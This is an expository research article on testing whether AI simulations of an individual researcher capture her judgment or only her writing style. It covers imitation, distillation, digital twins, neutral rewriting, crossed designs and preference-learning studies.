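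Earlier proposals to record researchers at work would have added to their workload. Liu and colleagues point out that many computer scientists now work through long written conversations with an AI agent, so the record already exists. Their system reads these conversations in the background, logs each question, decision, experiment, dead end and change of direction, and labels each one as the person's or the AI's. Without those labels, a model trained on the conversations to simulate Sauer would learn the AI's suggestions as if they were Sauer's.

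Liu and colleagues tested whether AI agents work better from such records than from a paper and its code. Agents using the records answered 93.7 percent of questions about the research correctly, compared with 72.4 percent for agents using the paper and code, and reproduced 64.4 percent of the results, compared with 57.4 percent. On five open-ended tasks, the records of failure sped up the work but sometimes kept a capable agent from trying anything new. The study didn't test whether a model can learn one person's judgment. The format removes hedges to save space, so a record of Sauer's work would keep her decisions but lose the phrases that show how sure she was.

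### Imitating ChatGPT

Attempts to copy ChatGPT gave an early demonstration that models learn style first. In 2023, a cheap way to build a chatbot was to fine-tune a small open model on ChatGPT's answers, and some developers reported results nearly as good as ChatGPT's. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) built such imitations in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, using up to 150 million tokens of conversations. About 70 crowd workers compared the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and rated around 70 percent of the imitations' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

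Tests with right answers told a different story:

| | LLaMA before training | LLaMA after imitating ChatGPT | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answers | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Correct answers to factual questions | 20% | 15% | 31% |

In the first and third rows, the last column compares ChatGPT's answer with a second answer it gave to the same question. The imitation's answers were almost as similar to ChatGPT's as ChatGPT's two answers were to each other, but the imitation had gained no knowledge, and it did worse on this test than before. When asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, it gave the same kind of overview, numbered list and summary as ChatGPT, but nearly everything in its answer was wrong. GPT-4's judgments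 showed the same trends as the crowd workers' judgments.

Imitation did work when the training data contained the skill in question. Gudibande and colleagues trained the same LLaMA model on about 6,000 factual questions like those in the test, with ChatGPT's answers, and its score rose from 20 to 27 percent. The general conversations had mainly taught the model ChatGPT's manner, which nearly all of them shared.

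These experiments are out of date in one respect. LLaMA, with 13 billion parameters or fewer, had far less knowledge than ChatGPT, while a leading model in late 2026 may have more knowledge of many subjects than the researcher it imitates. A simulated Sauer will therefore seldom make the crude factual errors that exposed LLaMA's imitations of ChatGPT. It is more likely to give a competent answer that Sauer wouldn't give, like the advice to send the model to Helsinki, and a factual test would not reveal that.

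### Learning from worked reasoning

In 2025, language models began to learn more than style from imitation. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that wrote long chains of thought before answering. DeepSeek had trained R1 largely by rewarding correct answers, and then fine-tuned smaller models on R1's written reasoning, a method called distillation.

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared six of these smaller models with versions that had not trained on R1's reasoning. Average accuracy on six kinds of reasoning problem rose from 85.7 to 90.0 percent, and on syllogisms from 83.9 to 96.4 percent. Remarkably little data may be enough, since Hu, Lu and colleagues report notable gains from fewer than 920 examples in *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*

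What the smaller models learned is less clear. In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) identified the stylistic patterns of successful reasoning and built artificial chains of thought that copied them. Models trained on the artificial chains did about as well as models trained on real ones. Training on the artificial chains improved performance even when they led to wrong answers. Lippmann and Yang conclude that reasoning ability depends heavily on surface patterns.

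A chain of reasoning that ends in a wrong answer can still be useful for training. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that models can learn more from a stronger model's failed attempts than from correct solutions annotated by people. It attributes this partly to the valid steps that failed attempts often contain, and partly to models learning more easily from text that resembles their own. Other models learned more from the human solutions after a language model reworded them.

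Some surface patterns are also useful. According to *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), a distilled model often wrote words such as "wait" and "maybe", tried things out and went back to earlier steps, while a model trained only by rewards almost never used those words. A model that writes "wait" and then rechecks a step has learned a useful habit through a phrase, but a model can also learn the phrase without the habit. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes small distilled models that repeated themselves or kept reflecting until they reached their length limit, without ever giving an answer. Yang, Huang and colleagues argue in *The Emperor's New Reasoning* that imitation of format overshadows real mathematical understanding in small fine-tuned models.

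### Competence or a person's judgment?

The gains from distillation are in general competence. A syllogism has the same answer whoever solves it, so higher accuracy does not mean that the smaller model makes decisions the way R1 does. Hu, Peng and colleagues measured one such decision, how much effort to spend on each problem, which resembles a researcher's judgment of when to stop.

They compared the length of each model's reasoning with the time people had needed for the same problems. For R1 the correlation was 0.64, so it tended to write more on problems that took people longer. For the smaller models it was 0.53 before they were trained on R1's reasoning and 0.34 afterwards. After that training, the smaller models wrote about as much as R1 overall, but they did not spend the extra words on the same problems. If anything, the way their reasoning length varied across problems matched R1's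 less than before (a correlation of 0.32, down from 0.39), although that drop could be chance.

Hu, Peng and colleagues attribute the drop in correlation with human times to the distilled models stretching all their reasoning by a factor of about 2.4, however hard the problem is. This cannot fully explain the drop, because they calculated the correlation from logarithms, and multiplying every length by the same number would leave it unchanged. The models must also have lengthened some answers more than others, in ways that had little to do with difficulty. Their other explanation, which fits the calculation in bits, is that fine-tuning gives every token the same weight, so a filler phrase counts as much as the step that solves the problem.

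The smaller models copied R1's manner and became more accurate, but they did not divide their effort as R1 did. Similarly, a simulated Sauer trained on her notes might reason better and sound more like her without sharing her sense of which results deserve three months of work.

A developer who has no record of Sauer's reasoning could have a model invent it. *TraceForge* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model wrote reasoning to fit known answers. Training on the invented reasoning worked better than training on the answers alone, and sometimes better than training on the original reasoning. The method is useful for building a capable model, but in a simulation of Sauer it would attach another model's reasons to her conclusions, and the student needs Sauer's own reasons.

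Real records of a researcher's decisions would be better, and it may be possible to collect enough of them to be useful. If Sauer's group wrote down four of her decisions every working day, with the options she rejected and her reasons, it would have 920 in about a year. Nobody has shown that 920 examples are enough to teach a model one person's judgment. GPT-4o did learn the hidden preferences of invented characters from their choices alone, which is encouraging, but those characters weighed the same five listed features every time, and no such list exists for research.

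Records of decisions would also let a developer change which text counts towards the loss. Gudibande and colleagues counted only ChatGPT's answers, not the users' questions. Similarly, a developer could show a model everything Sauer knew about a result, followed by her verdict, and count only the verdict. Her choice accounts for 3 of the 183 bits in a memo, but here it would account for the whole loss, which is why training a model directly on a researcher's ratings is attractive.

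## How can a test separate judgment from style?

A test can separate judgment from style by removing the style before anyone evaluates the responses, or by changing one of the two while keeping the other fixed. Testers can combine four controls, each of which rules out a different way for a simulation to pass without sharing the researcher's judgment.

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Neutral rewriting | Judges recognised the original's wording |
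| Questions on which the field disagrees | Any competent researcher would have given the same answers |
| Comparison with a field-average baseline and with a simulation of someone else | The simulation is a capable model that knows nothing particular about the original |
| Crossed design | Judges responded to voice and judgment together, and nobody knows how much each counted |

### Neutral rewriting

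Neutral rewriting means rewording a text in a plain common style while keeping its content. Suppose a tester rewrites the two replies about the student's result this way. Reply A becomes "The result is probably real. Pause the other project and spend three months finding out what carries the improvement across." Reply B becomes "The tests probably share a flaw. Before starting the project, check whether the student translated every question from one English set." A close colleague of Sauer's can still choose between them because the decisions and reasons are intact, but a reader who knows her only from her blog no longer has her style to go by.

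The tester has to rewrite both Sauer's real answers and the simulation's, using the same rewriter and instructions. Otherwise judges could identify hers because only they would keep a distinctive style.

Rewriting can also remove some of the judgment, especially degrees of confidence, because Sauer's hedges partly describe the evidence. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five language models paraphrase 397 one-sentence scientific findings. Depending on the model, between 37.5 and 64 percent of the paraphrases differed from the source in certainty. In their rewriting tasks, most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. Better prompts reduced the problem but did not remove it. Several of the models were small and cheap, so a stronger rewriter may do better.

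A rewriter who changes the meaning of an answer could spoil a test of Sauer. If "my guess is that the tests share a flaw" becomes "the tests share a flaw", colleagues who know how careful she is may decide that her own answer isn't hers. A rewriter might also replace both "suspiciously even" and "remarkably consistent" with "consistent", which loses the warning in the first phrase. To limit the damage, the tester can have Sauer and the simulation give a probability for each claim before the rewriting. Someone who is not a judge can then check that each rewritten answer keeps its original meaning.

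### Questions that divide the field

Rewriting doesn't help with the Helsinki reply, which is sensible advice in any wording. The tester therefore also needs diagnostic questions, which Sauer would answer differently from others in her field. One way to find them is to first ask each question to roughly ten other competent researchers and see how much they agree.

If nine in ten colleagues would decide as Sauer did on each of five questions, a well-informed stranger has a 59 percent chance of matching her on all five (0.9⁵). If the field splits evenly on each question, the chance is about 3 percent (0.5⁵).

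Researchers have often written most about the questions that divide their field, so a model can answer those by repeating published positions, as the simulated Dennett could on free will. Decisions that Sauer made at work but never wrote up are better test material. The tester should also include some contested questions on which she sided with the majority, because otherwise a simulation that disagreed with everyone would look a lot like her.

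### Comparing the simulation with other people

A simulated Sauer that matches 75 percent of Sauer's decisions may or may not capture anything specific to her. The tester can find out by scoring two other systems against her decisions on the same questions. The first, a field-average baseline, is the same model without her name or papers, instructed to answer as a competent researcher in the field. The second, a mismatched-person control, is a simulation built the same way from another person's papers, such as Tomas Brandt's. If the baseline scores 70 percent and the simulated Brandt 69, the information about Sauer adds about five points.

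Both comparisons are necessary. Gu and colleagues found, in a study of 217 researchers, that a stranger's papers can distract a model. A simulation could therefore beat the mismatched one merely because its own material did less harm.

The best evidence on how much these comparisons matter comes from digital twins of survey respondents, which are language models given information about a real person and asked to answer new questions as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic choices. They then asked the people and their twins the same questions in 19 new studies.

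They measured accuracy as one minus the difference between the two answers, divided by the range of the scale. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.833. They also measured the correlation between twins and people, which shows whether people who gave high answers had twins who did too.

| What the model knew about each person | Accuracy | Correlation |
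|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

With the 500 answers, the twins' accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.734 for a model with no information about anybody. The 500 answers added 0.002 to the accuracy achieved with 14 demographic facts, a difference that could easily be chance. Most people's answers are fairly close to the average, so a model that predicts the average person is seldom far wrong about anyone. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

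The correlations show that the twins had learned something about individuals. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen without any gain in accuracy. Suppose two people of similar background rate their feeling of lacking control as 2 and 4. Twins built from demographics answer 3 for both and are one point off each time. Twins built from the 500 answers say 3 and 5, which are also one point off but put the two people in the right order. Even so, 0.197 is a weak correlation. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not help, and the best correlation with any setting was 0.232.

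Other studies of survey twins found the same pattern. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, simulated 14,000 real respondents to the European Social Survey from profiles that included their country and personal values, then compared the simulated and real answers to 15 attitude questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers correlated 0.59 with the typical answer for someone with that profile, but only 0.28 with the actual person's answer. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 0.55 and 0.26. The real people's answers correlated 0.44 with the typical answer, so the simulated answers were more typical than the real ones. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports that predicting the average answer to each question scored higher than the language models.

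A simulation can reproduce an experiment's average effect without predicting how individual participants answer. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, examined a classic framing experiment, in which describing the same options differently changes people's choices. The change in wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and their digital twins' answers by 0.94. But among participants who saw the same wording, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.003. The median correlation across the paper's dozen experiments was 0.028.

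*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) concludes that low average error is not in itself evidence that a model has captured an individual. The same applies to a simulated researcher who agrees with the original three times in four. A researcher's papers are more relevant to research decisions than a personality test is to most survey questions, so a simulated Sauer might beat the baseline by a wider margin than the twins did. The tester would have to measure the baseline to find out.

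A simulation can also pass the mismatched-person control while adding little to the information it was given. In *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) built twins of 710 people who had talked to a stranger by video and then rated how much they liked the stranger. Each twin gave its own rating based on the transcript of its owner's conversation. When the researchers also gave the twins their owners' average rating from other conversations, the twins' ratings correlated 0.284 with the owners' real ones. With somebody else's average, the correlation fell to 0.005, so the information about the person mattered. But the twins had largely repeated the average they were given. A simple formula that combined this average with the rating a twin gave without it did at least as well, at 0.301. A developer who tells a simulated Sauer that she rejects 90 percent of suspiciously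 even results might likewise get a model that rejects nearly everything.

### One person's decisions in another's voice

Sauer's decisions normally come in Sauer's words, so statistics can do little to separate judgment from style afterwards. *Content vs. Form* (2026) reports that in a set of scored essays, measures of style could account for about 98 percent of the score differences that measures of content could explain. When two features are this closely linked, a tester has to separate them deliberately.

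A crossed design does this by combining each person's decisions with each person's voice. In the student's case, Sauer wants to check the translations before anybody starts the project. Brandt trusts results that somebody has replicated, so suppose he counts eleven languages as eleven replications and would start at once. The tester writes up both decisions, with their reasons, in both voices, and asks judges of each text whether it comes from Sauer. Suppose they say yes at these invented rates:

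| | In Sauer's voice | In Brandt's voice |
|---|---|---|
| Sauer's decision | 80% | 30% |
| Brandt's decision | 70% | 20% |

The effect of voice is the average of the first column minus the average of the second:

(80 + 70)/2 − (30 + 20)/2 = 50 points

The effect of judgment is the average of the first row minus the average of the second:

(80 + 30)/2 − (70 + 20)/2 = 10 points

An ordinary test would compare only Sauer's real memos, which score 80 percent, with Brandt's, which score 20 percent. Five-sixths of that difference comes from Sauer's voice, although the result would make the judges seem to know her work very well. A simulation that wrote like Sauer but decided like Brandt would score 70 percent, close to her own 80. Sauer would score only 30 percent if Brandt wrote up her decision.

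The effects of voice and judgment can also depend on each other. If judges attributed to Sauer 80 percent of the texts with both her decision and her voice, and 20 percent of the texts with any other combination, each feature would have an effect of 30 points on average, but neither would have any effect without the other. These judges would be worth recruiting, because a good voice would not make them overlook a wrong decision.

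The tester should use the same writer, human or machine, for all four texts, because a real memo next to three reconstructions might stand out for reasons unrelated to Sauer. It also helps to ask the judges both whether Sauer wrote the text and whether she would have made this decision. If judgment affects the second answer much more than the first, the judges can recognise her judgment but do not use it to decide authorship. With the rates in the table, the tester would need about 580 separate judgments for an 80 percent chance of detecting a ten-point effect, while two dozen would probably be enough to detect the effect of voice.

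Developers may already be producing such mixtures without meaning to. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, simulated a volunteer from more than ten years of private messages. Fine-tuning a small model on the messages mainly helped with everyday chat, where tone and brevity matter. Letting the model look up old messages helped more with questions about opinions. Seven people who had known the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real answer first more often than any simulated one. Five strangers who had read a short profile did not, and they significantly preferred one simulation's answers to the real ones. The study covers one person and very few judges, but fine-tuning and looking up messages seem to capture different things.

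Ye and colleagues also tried to improve their twins by changing only how they talked. The twins held simulated first conversations and then rated each other, and the ordinary twins' ratings correlated at 0.277 with how much the real pairs had liked each other. When Ye and colleagues trained the twins on people's recorded speech and adjusted the model's internal activity towards each person's manner, the correlation fell to 0.094. But the modified twins repeated whole sentences in 69 percent of their conversations, compared with 6 percent for the ordinary ones, so the result is better evidence of how these methods damage a conversation than of what a convincing voice would do.

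### Learning taste from ratings

Ratings avoid many of these difficulties because they contain no writing style. In *TIGER* (November 2026), Gu, Lin and colleagues tried to teach models the taste of individual researchers from ratings alone. They collected 400 real requests for research ideas and had five language models each propose one idea per request, for a total of 2,000 ideas. Two PhD students rated every idea from −2 to 2 by how much they liked it. Three language models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) scored the same ideas, so the experiment had five "researchers" with separate preferences.

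Gu, Lin and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3.8-27B to predict each of the five researchers' ratings, using the ideas for 320 requests and keeping the other 80 requests for testing. The test measured how often the model correctly ordered two ideas for the same request that the researcher had rated differently. Guessing would be right half the time. As a mismatched-person control, they also tested each model on the other researchers' preferences.

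| Whose preferences | Model trained on own ratings | On the other student's | On Terra's | On Gemini's | On Haiku's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 67.1% | 60.5% | 54.4% |
| PhD 2 | 80.0% | 74.6% | 62.0% | 53.0% | 45.8% |

Gu, Lin and colleagues report that each student's own model did best. But most of what it had learned was not particular to the student. For PhD 1, the student's own model beat guessing by 26.6 points, and the model trained on the other student's ratings beat guessing by 24.7, or 93 percent as much. For PhD 2, the figure was 82 percent. Training on the student's own ratings instead of the other student's added 1.9 points for PhD 1 and 5.3 for PhD 2.

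Gu, Lin and colleagues give no margins of error for these two differences. For a 9.0-point difference between two models on Haiku's preferences, they give a range from 5.6 to 12.5. If the margins for the students are about as wide, the 5.3-point difference is probably real and the 1.9-point difference might not be.

The gap might be even smaller if the control were a field average. The control here is one other person, apparently from the same laboratory. A model trained on the pooled ratings of twenty researchers would probably predict a student's ratings better than a model trained on one researcher's, since averaging cancels individual quirks and careless ratings. The highest achievable score is also unclear, because no student rated the same ideas twice.

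The three models trained on language models' scores predicted the students' preferences much less well. Some of that gap may arise because they also read a summary of the earlier literature, which the students' models did not. Still, the model trained on Haiku's scores was right less than half the time on PhD 2's preferences. A general-purpose language model is therefore a doubtful stand-in for the average human researcher, and a test that uses one may set the baseline too low.

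### Generating ideas to a researcher's taste

Gu, Lin and colleagues then used the five trained models to teach separate versions of a smaller one, Qwen3-8B, to propose ideas that each researcher would like. For every request, Qwen3-8B wrote eight ideas and got a higher reward for those that the researcher's model rated highly. A model trained this way can learn to raise its score with impressive wording, so they first had another model rewrite each idea, with instructions to use restrained, concrete language, remove words such as "paradigm-shifting", and preserve the uncertainty and scientific content. A separate quality judge took off points for faults such as misrepresenting earlier work or proposing a study that nobody could carry out.

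To test whether the rewriting mattered, they trained a version for GPT-5.6 Terra without it and had Terra compare the two. Terra preferred the version trained with rewriting in 45 of 76 pairs (59 percent). Guessing would produce a result at least that good about 7 percent of the time, so this is only weak evidence that rewriting helps. The full system also beat a version trained without the model of Terra's taste in 51 of 76 pairs and a version trained without the quality judge in 69, so general quality mattered more than personal taste, at least to Terra. A language model judged all three comparisons, so they do not show whether the students would have noticed any difference.

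Each student compared 30 pairs of final ideas, one from their own version and one from GPT-4.1, after neutral rewriting and without knowing which was which. PhD 1 preferred the idea from their own version in 19 pairs and PhD 2 in 17. Somebody choosing at random would reach 19 or more about 10 percent of the time, and 17 or more about 29 percent of the time. Neither result rules out chance, nor does the combined result of 36 out of 60.

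Even a clear win over GPT-4.1 would not have shown that the generator had learned an individual's taste, because a version that had learned only what the two students share might also win. The right test is to have each student compare ideas from PhD 1's version with ideas from PhD 2's. Gu, Lin and colleagues ran this comparison only with the language models as judges. The models preferred an idea from their own version in 128 of 180 judgments (71 percent). This is good evidence that the method can pick up differences between judges, although the judges were programs.

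TIGER also leaves out part of research judgment. The students chose among ideas that models had written, and they gave no reasons. A model trained on Sauer's ratings might learn to prefer ideas that check for flawed tests without ever proposing such a check itself.

### An original who disagrees with herself

All four controls use Sauer's own answers as the standard, but she might answer differently next month. Suppose each question has two possible answers and she gives her usual one 90 percent of the time. Her answers on two occasions would then agree 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A simulation that always gave her usual answer would match a fresh answer from her 90 percent of the time, the highest expected score possible in this case.

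Studies of digital twins often allow for people's inconsistency by dividing a twin's accuracy by the person's agreement with their own earlier answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes twins, built from two-hour interviews and survey answers, that scored 0.86 on this scale. Twins built only from demographics scored 0.74, so demographics alone were enough to reach most of that score. The survey twins that Peng and colleagues used had earlier scored 88 percent on a similar scale, but on new questions they were hardly more accurate than demographic twins.

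A more informative score starts at the baseline and ends at the highest score the simulation can expect. If the simulated Sauer matches 75 percent of her decisions, the field-average baseline is 70 and the maximum is 90, it has covered

(75 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 25 percent

of the distance. Dividing 75 by 90 instead would give a flattering 83 percent. *Item-Mean Surrogates* reports a measure of this kind for survey twins. It looks only at how a person's answer to a question differs from the average answer, and asks how much of that difference other information can predict. The person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 percent of it, and GPT-4.1-mini recovered 10 percent.

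To estimate Sauer's consistency, the tester must ask her some questions twice, far enough apart that she has forgotten her first answers. This takes more of her limited time, and she may change her mind for a good reason in between. If she does, a simulation that matches her old answer is out of date, and the tester should score it against the new one.

Testers can also compare a simulation's choices with the real researcher's later work, if they check that the simulation does better than a forecast based only on current trends, such as the topic-trend baseline in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026). If the researcher is alive and willing, they can ask her which of several rewritten answers she would stand by. This fits the argument in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) that tests of personalised research tools need real users.
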